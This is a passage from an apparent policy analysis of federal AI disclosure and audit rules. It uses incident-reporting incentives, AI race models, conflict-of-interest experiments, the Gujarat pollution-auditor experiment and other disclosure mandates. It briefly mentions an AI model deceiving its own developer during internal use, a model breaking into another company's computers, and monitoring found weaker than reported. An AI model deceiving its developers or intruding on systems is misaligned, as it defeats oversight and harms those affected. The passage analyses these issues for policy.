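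More recent theory suggests that readers can learn more from disclosure, within limits. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, models a sender who investigates in secret and can misreport only to a limited extent. In equilibrium, the reader is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. The reader still doesn't learn what the sender failed to discover, which may be what matters for a new AI model.

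### When it pays to report an incident

It is harder to motivate a company to report incidents than to publish test results, because an incident report discloses the company's own failure. The standard economic treatment, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), adds self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. It finds that the authority saves resources because it doesn't have to detect those who come forward, and that people who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

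For example, if the fine is $10 million and the chance of being caught is one in ten, an offender who stays silent pays $1 million on average. If the authority charges $1 million, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses, offenders have reason to confess. They still expect to pay about as much for causing harm, so the scheme deters as much as before, and investigators can concentrate on the few who stay silent.

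For an AI company, reputation matters at least as much as fines. A simple extension adds it. The company reports if

r + c ≤ p(f + c′)

where r is the penalty it pays after reporting, c is the damage to its reputation from the report, p is the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident, f is the fine for hiding it, and c′ is the damage from exposure. The left side is the cost of reporting and the right side is the expected cost of silence.

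The amounts in the table are invented and are given in millions of dollars. The starting case has no penalty for reporting, $20 million of reputational damage from a report, a $1 million fine for concealment (the maximum under California's law) and $100 million of damage from exposure.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery chance 10% | 20 | 10.1 | Silence |
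| Discovery chance 30% | 20 | 30.3 | Report |
| Discovery chance 10%, fine raised to 100 | 20 | 20 | Equal, so it reports |
| Discovery chance 10%, confidential report costs only 5 | 5 | 10.1 | Report |
| Discovery chance 30%, exposure costs only 20 | 20 | 6.3 | Silence |

A $1 million fine would only lower the chance of discovery at which the company reports from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. Getting the company to report at a 10 percent chance would take a $100 million fine. The daily fines in the June draft could reach that amount if a court counted every day of a hundred-day concealment. Otherwise, spending on detection would do more to encourage reporting.

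Detection depends on the kind of incident. A company may notice if another developer's model breaks into its computers, but when a model deceives its own developer during internal use, probably only the staff know, and the chance of discovery depends on whether one of them talks or an auditor reads the logs. A federal law could therefore set a higher fine than California's and still produce fewer reports, if it preempted California's whistleblower protections or Illinois's coming audits without replacing them.

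The last row of the table shows that the incentive to report depends heavily on people punishing a cover-up more harshly than the incident itself. If exposure would hurt the company no more than an honest report, the chance of discovery must be about 95 percent before reporting is the better choice. The company acts on its own estimate of p, so a capable investigator it has never heard of won't affect its decision.

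Making reports confidential, as California does, is an easy way to get more of them, but it weakens a company's incentive to prevent incidents. A company that reports everything may still have too many incidents, because its financial incentive to prevent one is no larger than the cost of reporting it or of concealing it, whichever is lower. In the starting case an incident costs the company $10.1 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 30 percent increases that cost to $20 million, since the company now reports. Making the report confidential lowers it to $5 million. If preventing the incident meant delaying a release and losing $200 million in sales, the company would go ahead with the release in all three cases. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme avoids this loss of deterrence because the authority sets the penalty for reporting to match the expected penalty for silence. A law with no penalty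 for the underlying harm can't do that. Confidential reports can still be useful, but only if the officials who receive them can act on the danger, and California's officials have no power to stop a model.

### What rivals learn

Published information also reaches competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the best-known model of how this could be dangerous. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where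 e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model compares three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability.

With full information, risk comes from close races. If two teams with enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader would score 0.5 at full safety, and the rival could overtake it by cutting safety to 0.6. So the leader cuts its own safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2. The rival could match that only by dropping safety altogether, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of one point or more would have allowed full safety here.

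When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks because they expect to be behind. The winner is then dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities vary widely, that is less likely than two teams being close. The table gives the chance of disaster in three settings, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
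|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top row is why the model is known as an argument for secrecy. In the middle row, where enmity is lower and capability counts for less than risk-taking, sharing what each team knows makes the race safer. In the bottom row, adding three competitors raises the risk far more than publicity does. Total ignorance is always safest, but companies know what their own models can do and no law can change that, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

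Much of this depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win, which makes a tiny advantage worth a large sacrifice of safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption by modelling two states competing for a military technology and giving the weaker performer some chance of winning. A "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the better performer wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, about 65 percent if m is 6, and over 99 percent if m is 50.

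Publicity then has two opposing effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they discover they are close. At low decisiveness the first effect is stronger, since cutting corners gains little even in a close race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches 6 and riskier above that. The added risk above that point can be small. For the same µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas, which assume that the better performer always wins, give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

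Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the two effects with cold-war cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate public information might have calmed that race. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 intensified competition, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases show that both mechanisms are plausible, but they can't be used to determine the value of m for frontier AI, which the researchers admit is hard to measure.

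There is some reason to think decisiveness is high, because the race models associate it with predictable progress, and AI companies spend as though more computing power will reliably produce better systems. On the other hand, several companies now sell frontier AI systems side by side, so finishing a month behind is not the total defeat that the race models assume. That assumption fits better if developers believe the first AI able to improve itself will put its owner permanently ahead.

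Two further findings make the calming effect of publicity less certain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option, whereas the theory predicts that a competitor that learns it is hopelessly behind will stop cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. AI companies are closer to this situation, since any of them could cause a catastrophe with a model that isn't the best on the market.

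Both race models concern information about capability, so they give hardly any reason to keep safety practices secret. A model report appears when the model does, and by then rivals can try the model themselves, so they learn little more from the report about how far ahead the company is. The race models do give a reason to be careful about publishing the abilities of unreleased systems, but a federal law could keep reports about those systems confidential, as California and New York do.

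Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing already encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. Armstrong and colleagues, whose results favour secrecy in some settings, note that it can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. For example, two developers that would both prefer to test for longer can't easily agree to do so if neither can see what the other is doing.

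Published frameworks would help with that if they are specific and true. But seeing a rival's practices is useful for an agreement only if breaking the agreement has consequences. When a competitor's new framework shows that it has loosened its limits, a developer learns mainly that its own caution now puts it at a greater competitive disadvantage, and California's law leaves the developer free to loosen its limits too.

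## Experiments on self-reporting and outside auditors

Voluntary disclosure works as the theory predicts only if readers treat silence as bad news, and audits improve on it only if auditors tell the truth about the companies that hire them. Researchers have tested both conditions in controlled experiments on volunteers and factories, not on AI companies.

### Withholding bad news

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling theory in a laboratory. A sender had private information and could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed. The theory predicts that nearly every sender will disclose, but senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on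 average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

The earlier example of four developers, with safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, shows how slightly credulous readers can make silence worthwhile for low-scoring developers. Fully sceptical readers would assume that a silent developer has a score of 30. If they assume 45 instead, the developer with 30 gains 15 points by not publishing, while the other three still do better by publishing. If they assume 55, the developer with 50 also stays silent.

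People who read model reports seldom find out what a developer left out, so they have few chances to learn how suspicious to be of omissions. Officials who receive unredacted documents could learn this faster. The experiment also supports making disclosure compulsory, since senders who were free to withhold information did so in the way a critic of voluntary transparency would expect. But a legal duty removes that freedom only for the facts specified in the law.

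### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Companies that write safety frameworks profit from releasing their models. Readers know this, so they might allow for the bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied whether people do so when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes one of the team's experiments, in which 146 Carnegie Mellon students, divided into advisers and estimators, judged the value of the cash in six jars.

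Cain and his co-authors found that people discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because advisers felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate and because they expected listeners to discount what they said. Suppose an adviser would have overstated a jar's value by $2, but overstates it by $5 once the listener knows about the conflict. If the listener takes off only $2, the estimate is still $3 too high, and the listener would have done better without the warning.

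In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the main experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, who did not discount it more because of the disclosure.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) lists several in which disclosure improved the advice, and *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein) found that it can lead advisers to avoid conflicts. Cain and Banker doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their subject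 is medicine, but AI companies probably have a similar problem, because staff who have spent a year building a model may sincerely believe that it is safe, and their report won't look like a deliberate lie.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require audit reports to list the auditors' conflicts of interest and licensed verifiers to report their funding sources. The experiments give little reason to think that readers would correct for any resulting bias. Having to report a conflict might persuade an auditor to give up a consulting contract with a company it audits, but it would not remove the conflict created by the audit fee itself.

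### The auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence about audit fees comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. An outside firm visits the plant three times a year, measures its water and air pollution, and reports to the state's pollution board. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when auditing a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

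Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. The new rules made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
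- the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor;
- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

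The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also re-measured a sample of those plants without warning their auditors.

Auditors working under the old system reported a suspicious number of plants just below the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, they placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to comply but high enough to be believable. Re-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range. They also found 59 percent over the limit, compared with the 7 percent the auditors had reported.

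The table compares the two groups late in the second year. The figures for all pollutants are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned, centrally paid and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| All pollutants: readings over the limit, according to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
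| Particulates: readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors missed or hid about two-thirds of the violations. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although auditors still reported too many plants just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

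The plants under the new rules then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. Part of it came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to about 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine.

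The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. Plants slightly over the limit did less, likely because they had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the board's inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close it or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time. For plants at up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

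Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how well any of them would work alone. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their own auditors, an auditor who faced re-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

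### Who chooses and pays an AI company's auditor

Illinois's audit requirement resembles the old system in Gujarat because the developer will choose and pay its auditor. The Illinois requirement has general wording on competence and accepted practice instead of Gujarat's certificates, limits on repeat business and threat of a ban.

Bullock predicts a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something had gone wrong would discourage a company from hiring an auditor who approves everything. The low price of audits in Gujarat fits that prediction. But the experiment also casts some doubt on Bullock's remedy, which is for federal officials to set rules on licences, conflicts of interest and minimum standards. Gujarat already had rules on auditors' qualifications and conduct, and its auditors filed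 false reports anyway. They became more honest when the plants stopped choosing and paying them and somebody re-checked their work.

AI auditors might have more to lose than the audit firms in Gujarat, because there are few frontier developers and a false audit of one could destroy the auditor's reputation. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but say recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

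Andrew Freedman of Fathom calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in the endorsements that Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected. Whether competition helps depends on what the customers want. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another experiment with jars of coins, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Those clients needed accurate information. Gujarat's plants wanted a clean report, so competition rewarded leniency. An AI developer about to release a model is in much the same position as the plants.

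The July FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem. The developer would hire and pay the auditor for the yearly compliance audit, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Gujarat's flat fee served the same purpose. A strict auditor could still lose next year's contract, a threat that random assignment removed in Gujarat.

The largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Freedman presumably means something like this in saying that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The threat of losing a licence would be a strong incentive if failures were common and visible, but catastrophes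 are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years. The bill would also shield it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

Officials could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. This is similar to Gujarat's re-checks, except that those covered a known 20 percent of readings, while the bill leaves the frequency to officials, who might never order one. Developers would also still choose their own verifiers from those with a licence. If the government assigned verifiers instead, officials would have to set the fees too, since developers might otherwise bargain over payment. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has asked the bill's sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

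Even an auditor with little incentive to be strict would see things that the public does not. Under the July text, auditors would get access to unredacted documents, internal records, staff and computer systems. Such access can change an outsider's judgement. After the evaluation group METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from a public risk report, it concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, another of the bill's supporters, values outside evaluation partly because it could show how companies use models internally. A developer might also fix an embarrassing gap before the auditor arrived.

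However, Gujarat's auditors also had access to the plants and could take samples, and many still reported false numbers. Access without independence would probably help most after an accident. The July text would require the largest developers and their verifiers to keep unredacted assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, so investigators could find out what a verifier had known. Before an accident, a false clean report could do harm by reassuring people. Gujarat's pollution board at least knew its audits were unreliable and largely ignored them.

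### Auditing without an agreed measure

Gujarat's re-checks could expose a false reading because the auditor and the re-checker sampled the same pollutant at the same place with the same technology, and compared the result with a legal limit, which for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Catastrophic risk from AI has no agreed measure like this. If one team gets a model to give dangerous help with a pathogen and another team testing the same model does not, the second team may be dishonest, or it may have had less time or skill. Paying auditors for accuracy, as Gujarat did, would work badly here because it would reward them for predicting what the other team would find.

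Some parts of an AI audit are mostly questions of fact, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, ran them on the version it released, and reported all the results. Two honest auditors should agree on the answers, so a second check could catch an auditor who lied. Independent audits could therefore make specific disclosures considerably more truthful. They would help much less with a vague framework, which makes few checkable claims, or with the broader judgement of whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

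Random assignment would also be harder for frontier AI, because few companies train frontier models and an auditor would have to learn each one's systems. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of plants to divide among them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

Better audits reduced pollution in Gujarat only where the board was likely to punish the violations they revealed. Its punishments were serious; in the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off. A federal law that required only disclosure and audits would not punish a developer for releasing a model it had honestly reported as dangerous. Developers under such a law would be more like the plants slightly over the limit, which got more honest auditors but polluted about as much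 as before.

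## What disclosure mandates achieved in other fields

For decades, governments have required companies to publish safety and pollution data, and researchers have measured what happened afterwards. Most of these studies compare companies that had to disclose with similar ones that did not. If yearly violations fall from 10 to 6 in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second, researchers credit the rule with a reduction of three, since one violation would probably have disappeared anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

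### Mandates that made companies safer or cleaner

In 1996 Congress required US water suppliers to give customers a yearly report listing any violations of federal limits on contaminants. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the larger ones, which had to mail the report, cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent.

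*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) extended the work to 46,900 suppliers nationwide. Suppliers with more than 500 customers had to publish the report, for example in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide it on request. Baker and his co-authors matched suppliers above the cutoff with similar ones below it. Health-related violations fell by about 0.04 per supplier per year from an average of 0.12, or about a third, and the reduction lasted until the data ended in 2001.

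Households can't normally switch water supplier, so lost sales are unlikely to explain the result. Political pressure also seems unlikely, because suppliers responded about equally whatever the income, race or politics of their area. Baker and colleagues think operators most likely learned to prevent violations once they had to account for them every year, though they had no data on what operators changed. If so, the gain came more from preparing the disclosure than from anyone reading it. The estimated effect disappears in one version of the analysis that leaves out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so the larger suppliers may have produced most of it.

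More publicity had no consistent extra effect. Suppliers that also had to mail their reports or post them online did better in only some versions of the analysis.

In mining, republishing safety records that were already public does seem to have improved safety. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, made mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission include these records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11 percent compared with mines whose owners were not registered. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives 13 percent for injuries, from a draft of the study. Productivity also seems to have fallen, probably as a result of the added safety.

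Christensen and his co-authors also found signs in share prices that the filings made investors more aware of mine safety. Republishing a record can therefore help if it reaches people who were not already looking at it. A federal AI law could try this by requiring publicly traded developers to list their incidents in their financial reports.

Researchers can use the greenhouse gas rules to separate the effect of publishing emissions from the effect of measuring them. Large US industrial plants have had to measure their emissions since 2010 and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which first published the figures in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these plants with Canadian ones, which had disclosed their emissions since 2004. The US plants' emissions fell by 7.9 percent after publication but had not fallen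 significantly while the plants were reporting only to the EPA.

Plants seem to have used the figures to compare themselves with one another. A plant's emissions relative to those of similar plants predicted how much it later cut them, and the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31 percent. Plants certified their own reports. The EPA ran electronic checks and could impose fines, but it had not taken any enforcement action.

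Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public. The reductions were larger at plants in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that companies were trying to prepare for future laws or prevent them. If AI developers behave more carefully for the same reason, a federal law that blocked stricter state rules would weaken their incentive by removing the threat of those rules.

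The largest effect in these studies comes from publicity about workplace violations. In 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a national policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection's fines passed $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not announce these thresholds. A workplace fined $39,000 should be much like one fined $41,000, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could compare what happened just above and just below each threshold. Johnson's 2017 draft describes a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, which OSHA fined $73,275. The local newspaper carried the story the same day.

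After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. One release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections. But according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson thinks this is because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions.

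This result offers only limited support for company self-disclosure, because OSHA's own inspectors had found the violations and the companies had broken existing safety standards. The closest equivalent for AI would be a regulator announcing that an auditor had caught a developer breaking a rule.

### The disappearing effect of restaurant grades

The evidence for the hygiene grades posted in Los Angeles restaurant windows is weaker than the evidence for the water or workplace rules, although *Full Disclosure* uses the grades as its model of a working action cycle. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles County, compared with the rest of California, after grading began in January 1998. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure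 through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20 percent result in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified.

Ho and his co-authors had accepted the finding too, and planned to use hospital admissions to judge a randomised trial of grading in the Seattle area, but admissions there fluctuated too much to show even a 20 percent effect. To find out why Los Angeles was different, they collected more years of California data and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California shortly before grading started. Illness was already falling when restaurants began posting grades. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade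 restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the method produced almost the same estimated effect. When the researchers compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected the statistical model, the estimated effect of grading was close to zero.

Jin and Leslie defended their comparison with the rest of the state in a reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They agreed that the decline was not significant when compared with Southern California alone, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Ho and his co-authors had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. It would also be odd for the spillover into Orange County to be twice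 as large as the decline in Los Angeles itself.

The re-analysis covers only illness. Jin and Leslie also found that diners paid attention to the grades and that restaurants' inspection scores rose, and nobody has overturned those results. But scores are informative only if inspections are reliable. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concluded that New York's grades were unreliable because inspectors differed so much from one another.

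An AI disclosure law could easily produce the same false appearance of success. Legislators tend to act after a bad year, as Congress may do after the incidents of summer 2026. Developers would probably tighten their controls after such a year even without a new law, but in a simple before-and-after comparison, the law would appear to have caused the improvement.

### Better published figures, worse or unchanged outcomes

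New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published figures for both from November 1992. Early studies of New York found large improvements, but they counted only patients who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) covered all elderly heart attack patients in Medicare from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, and compared the two states with the rest of the country.

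Dranove and colleagues found that after report cards on heart surgery were introduced, surgery shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall costs rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. In an earlier survey that they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

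A surgeon's published death rate can improve while more patients die. Suppose 100 people need a bypass. Eighty are moderately ill, and 2 percent of them die after surgery. The other 20 are severely ill, and 10 percent of them die with surgery and 20 percent without it. A surgeon who operates on everyone can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6 percent. If the surgeon refuses the severely ill, the published rate falls to 2 percent, but expected deaths among the 100 rise to 5.6. New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but only using what was in the records, and surgeons who had examined the patients knew more.

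AI developers also have some control over which models count toward their published records. Under California's law, a company could improve its record by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use. Anyone judging a developer's safety would need data on its unreleased models, just as Dranove and his co-authors had to follow patients who never had surgery.

Reported figures can also improve because companies misreport them. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, factories report their own releases of toxic chemicals, and reported emissions fell sharply. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports on air pollution with readings from EPA monitors and found that measured levels had not always fallen as much as the reported emissions.

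They also checked the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in many large sets of naturally occurring numbers, in which about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9. Guessed or invented numbers tend not to fit this pattern. The factories' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit it either, which suggested that those figures were inaccurate.

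Later studies are more favourable. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead figures had become more reliable. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) tested total releases from 7,684 sites and found no sign of widespread error or manipulation. That study combined all chemicals, so it could easily miss a problem with one or two of them.

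Mistakes can also make a factory look worse than it is. Reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found figures in the inventory suggesting that emissions were dangerous and regulators had failed to act, then discovered the figures were wrong.

In each of these cases, somebody could check the reports against another source, such as an air monitor or Gujarat's re-checks of its pollution auditors. Outsiders have no equivalent way to verify what happens inside an AI company.

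### What the successful mandates had in common

The table compares disclosure about catastrophic risk from AI with the four mandates that seem to have worked, which cover water, mines, greenhouse gases and workplaces.

| Feature | The four successful mandates | Catastrophic risk from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Violations, injuries, tonnes of gas | No agreed measure; developers choose their own tests and thresholds |
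| Frequent events | Thousands of violations or continuous emissions | No catastrophe so far, and few reportable incidents |
| Comparable companies | Many sites doing similar work | A few developers with different models and tests |
| An audience that can respond | Workers, investors and legislators, but not water customers | Business customers can switch, but the public can't avoid the risk |
| A safety standard behind the disclosure | Yes for water, mines and workplaces; no for greenhouse gases | None under a disclosure-only law |

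The last feature is probably the most important for a disclosure-only law. Water suppliers, mines and workplaces had legal standards to meet, and the disclosures showed when they had failed. Readers needed no expertise to see that a violation was bad, and managers knew what to fix. A model report can reveal a comparable violation only if the developer has broken a specific promise in its own framework.

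Greenhouse gas reporting is the best precedent for a disclosure-only AI law. It worked without a legal limit on emissions, outside verification or any actual penalties. But a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every plant, so a manager could see which similar plants were doing better. AI developers could also learn from each other's reports, and because there are so few developers, they would probably read the reports closely. If one company tests its models' resistance to theft for six weeks and another for two days, the second might be embarrassed into doing more.

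That comparison is possible only if both describe their tests in the same terms. A federal law could supply two of the missing features by requiring a common format and a shared set of tests, without setting a safety standard. But developers could then improve their scores artificially, as surgeons did.

The audience's ability to choose matters less than action cycle theory suggests. Water suppliers improved even though their customers had no alternative, and Tomar found little pressure from customers or investors. This supports the case for AI disclosure, because people exposed to a catastrophe can't escape it by choosing another product. But the workplace study found no improvement where workers had little power to respond.

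These features don't guarantee success. Heart surgery had a measurable outcome, frequent operations, comparable hospitals and patients who could choose between them, but the report cards still harmed patients. A missing feature doesn't prove that disclosure fails, either. Researchers can estimate an effect only with a measurable outcome, many events and a comparison group, so their studies leave out most of the mandates that resemble AI disclosure.

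The water reports prevented only about a third of health-related violations. The mining study is a closer guide for an AI law that repeated California's duties, because it measured what a second disclosure added, an effect of about 11 percent. Both figures concern everyday failures, so they would apply to catastrophic risk only if the failures that disclosure prevents are the ones that would have led to a catastrophe.

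### Why researchers can't measure the effect on catastrophes

Even foodborne illness is too erratic for some of these methods. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, but a few outbreaks cause most admissions. In 2014 a single outbreak linked to the poultry producer Foster Farms sickened 490 Californians and put 38 percent of them in hospital. Those hospitalizations might equal nearly a fifth of the state's foodborne admissions in a typical year. In a 2017 version of their paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, Ho and his co-authors found that methods strict enough to avoid false positives could also miss a substantial real effect.

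AI catastrophes would be far harder to study than water violations. The national water study had more than 560,000 yearly observations, and violations occurred in 6.9 percent of them. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year, and a disclosure law halves it to 1 percent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 90 percent with the law and 82 percent without it, so a decade with no catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the law had worked. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need around 2,300 years of data with the law and another 2,300 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

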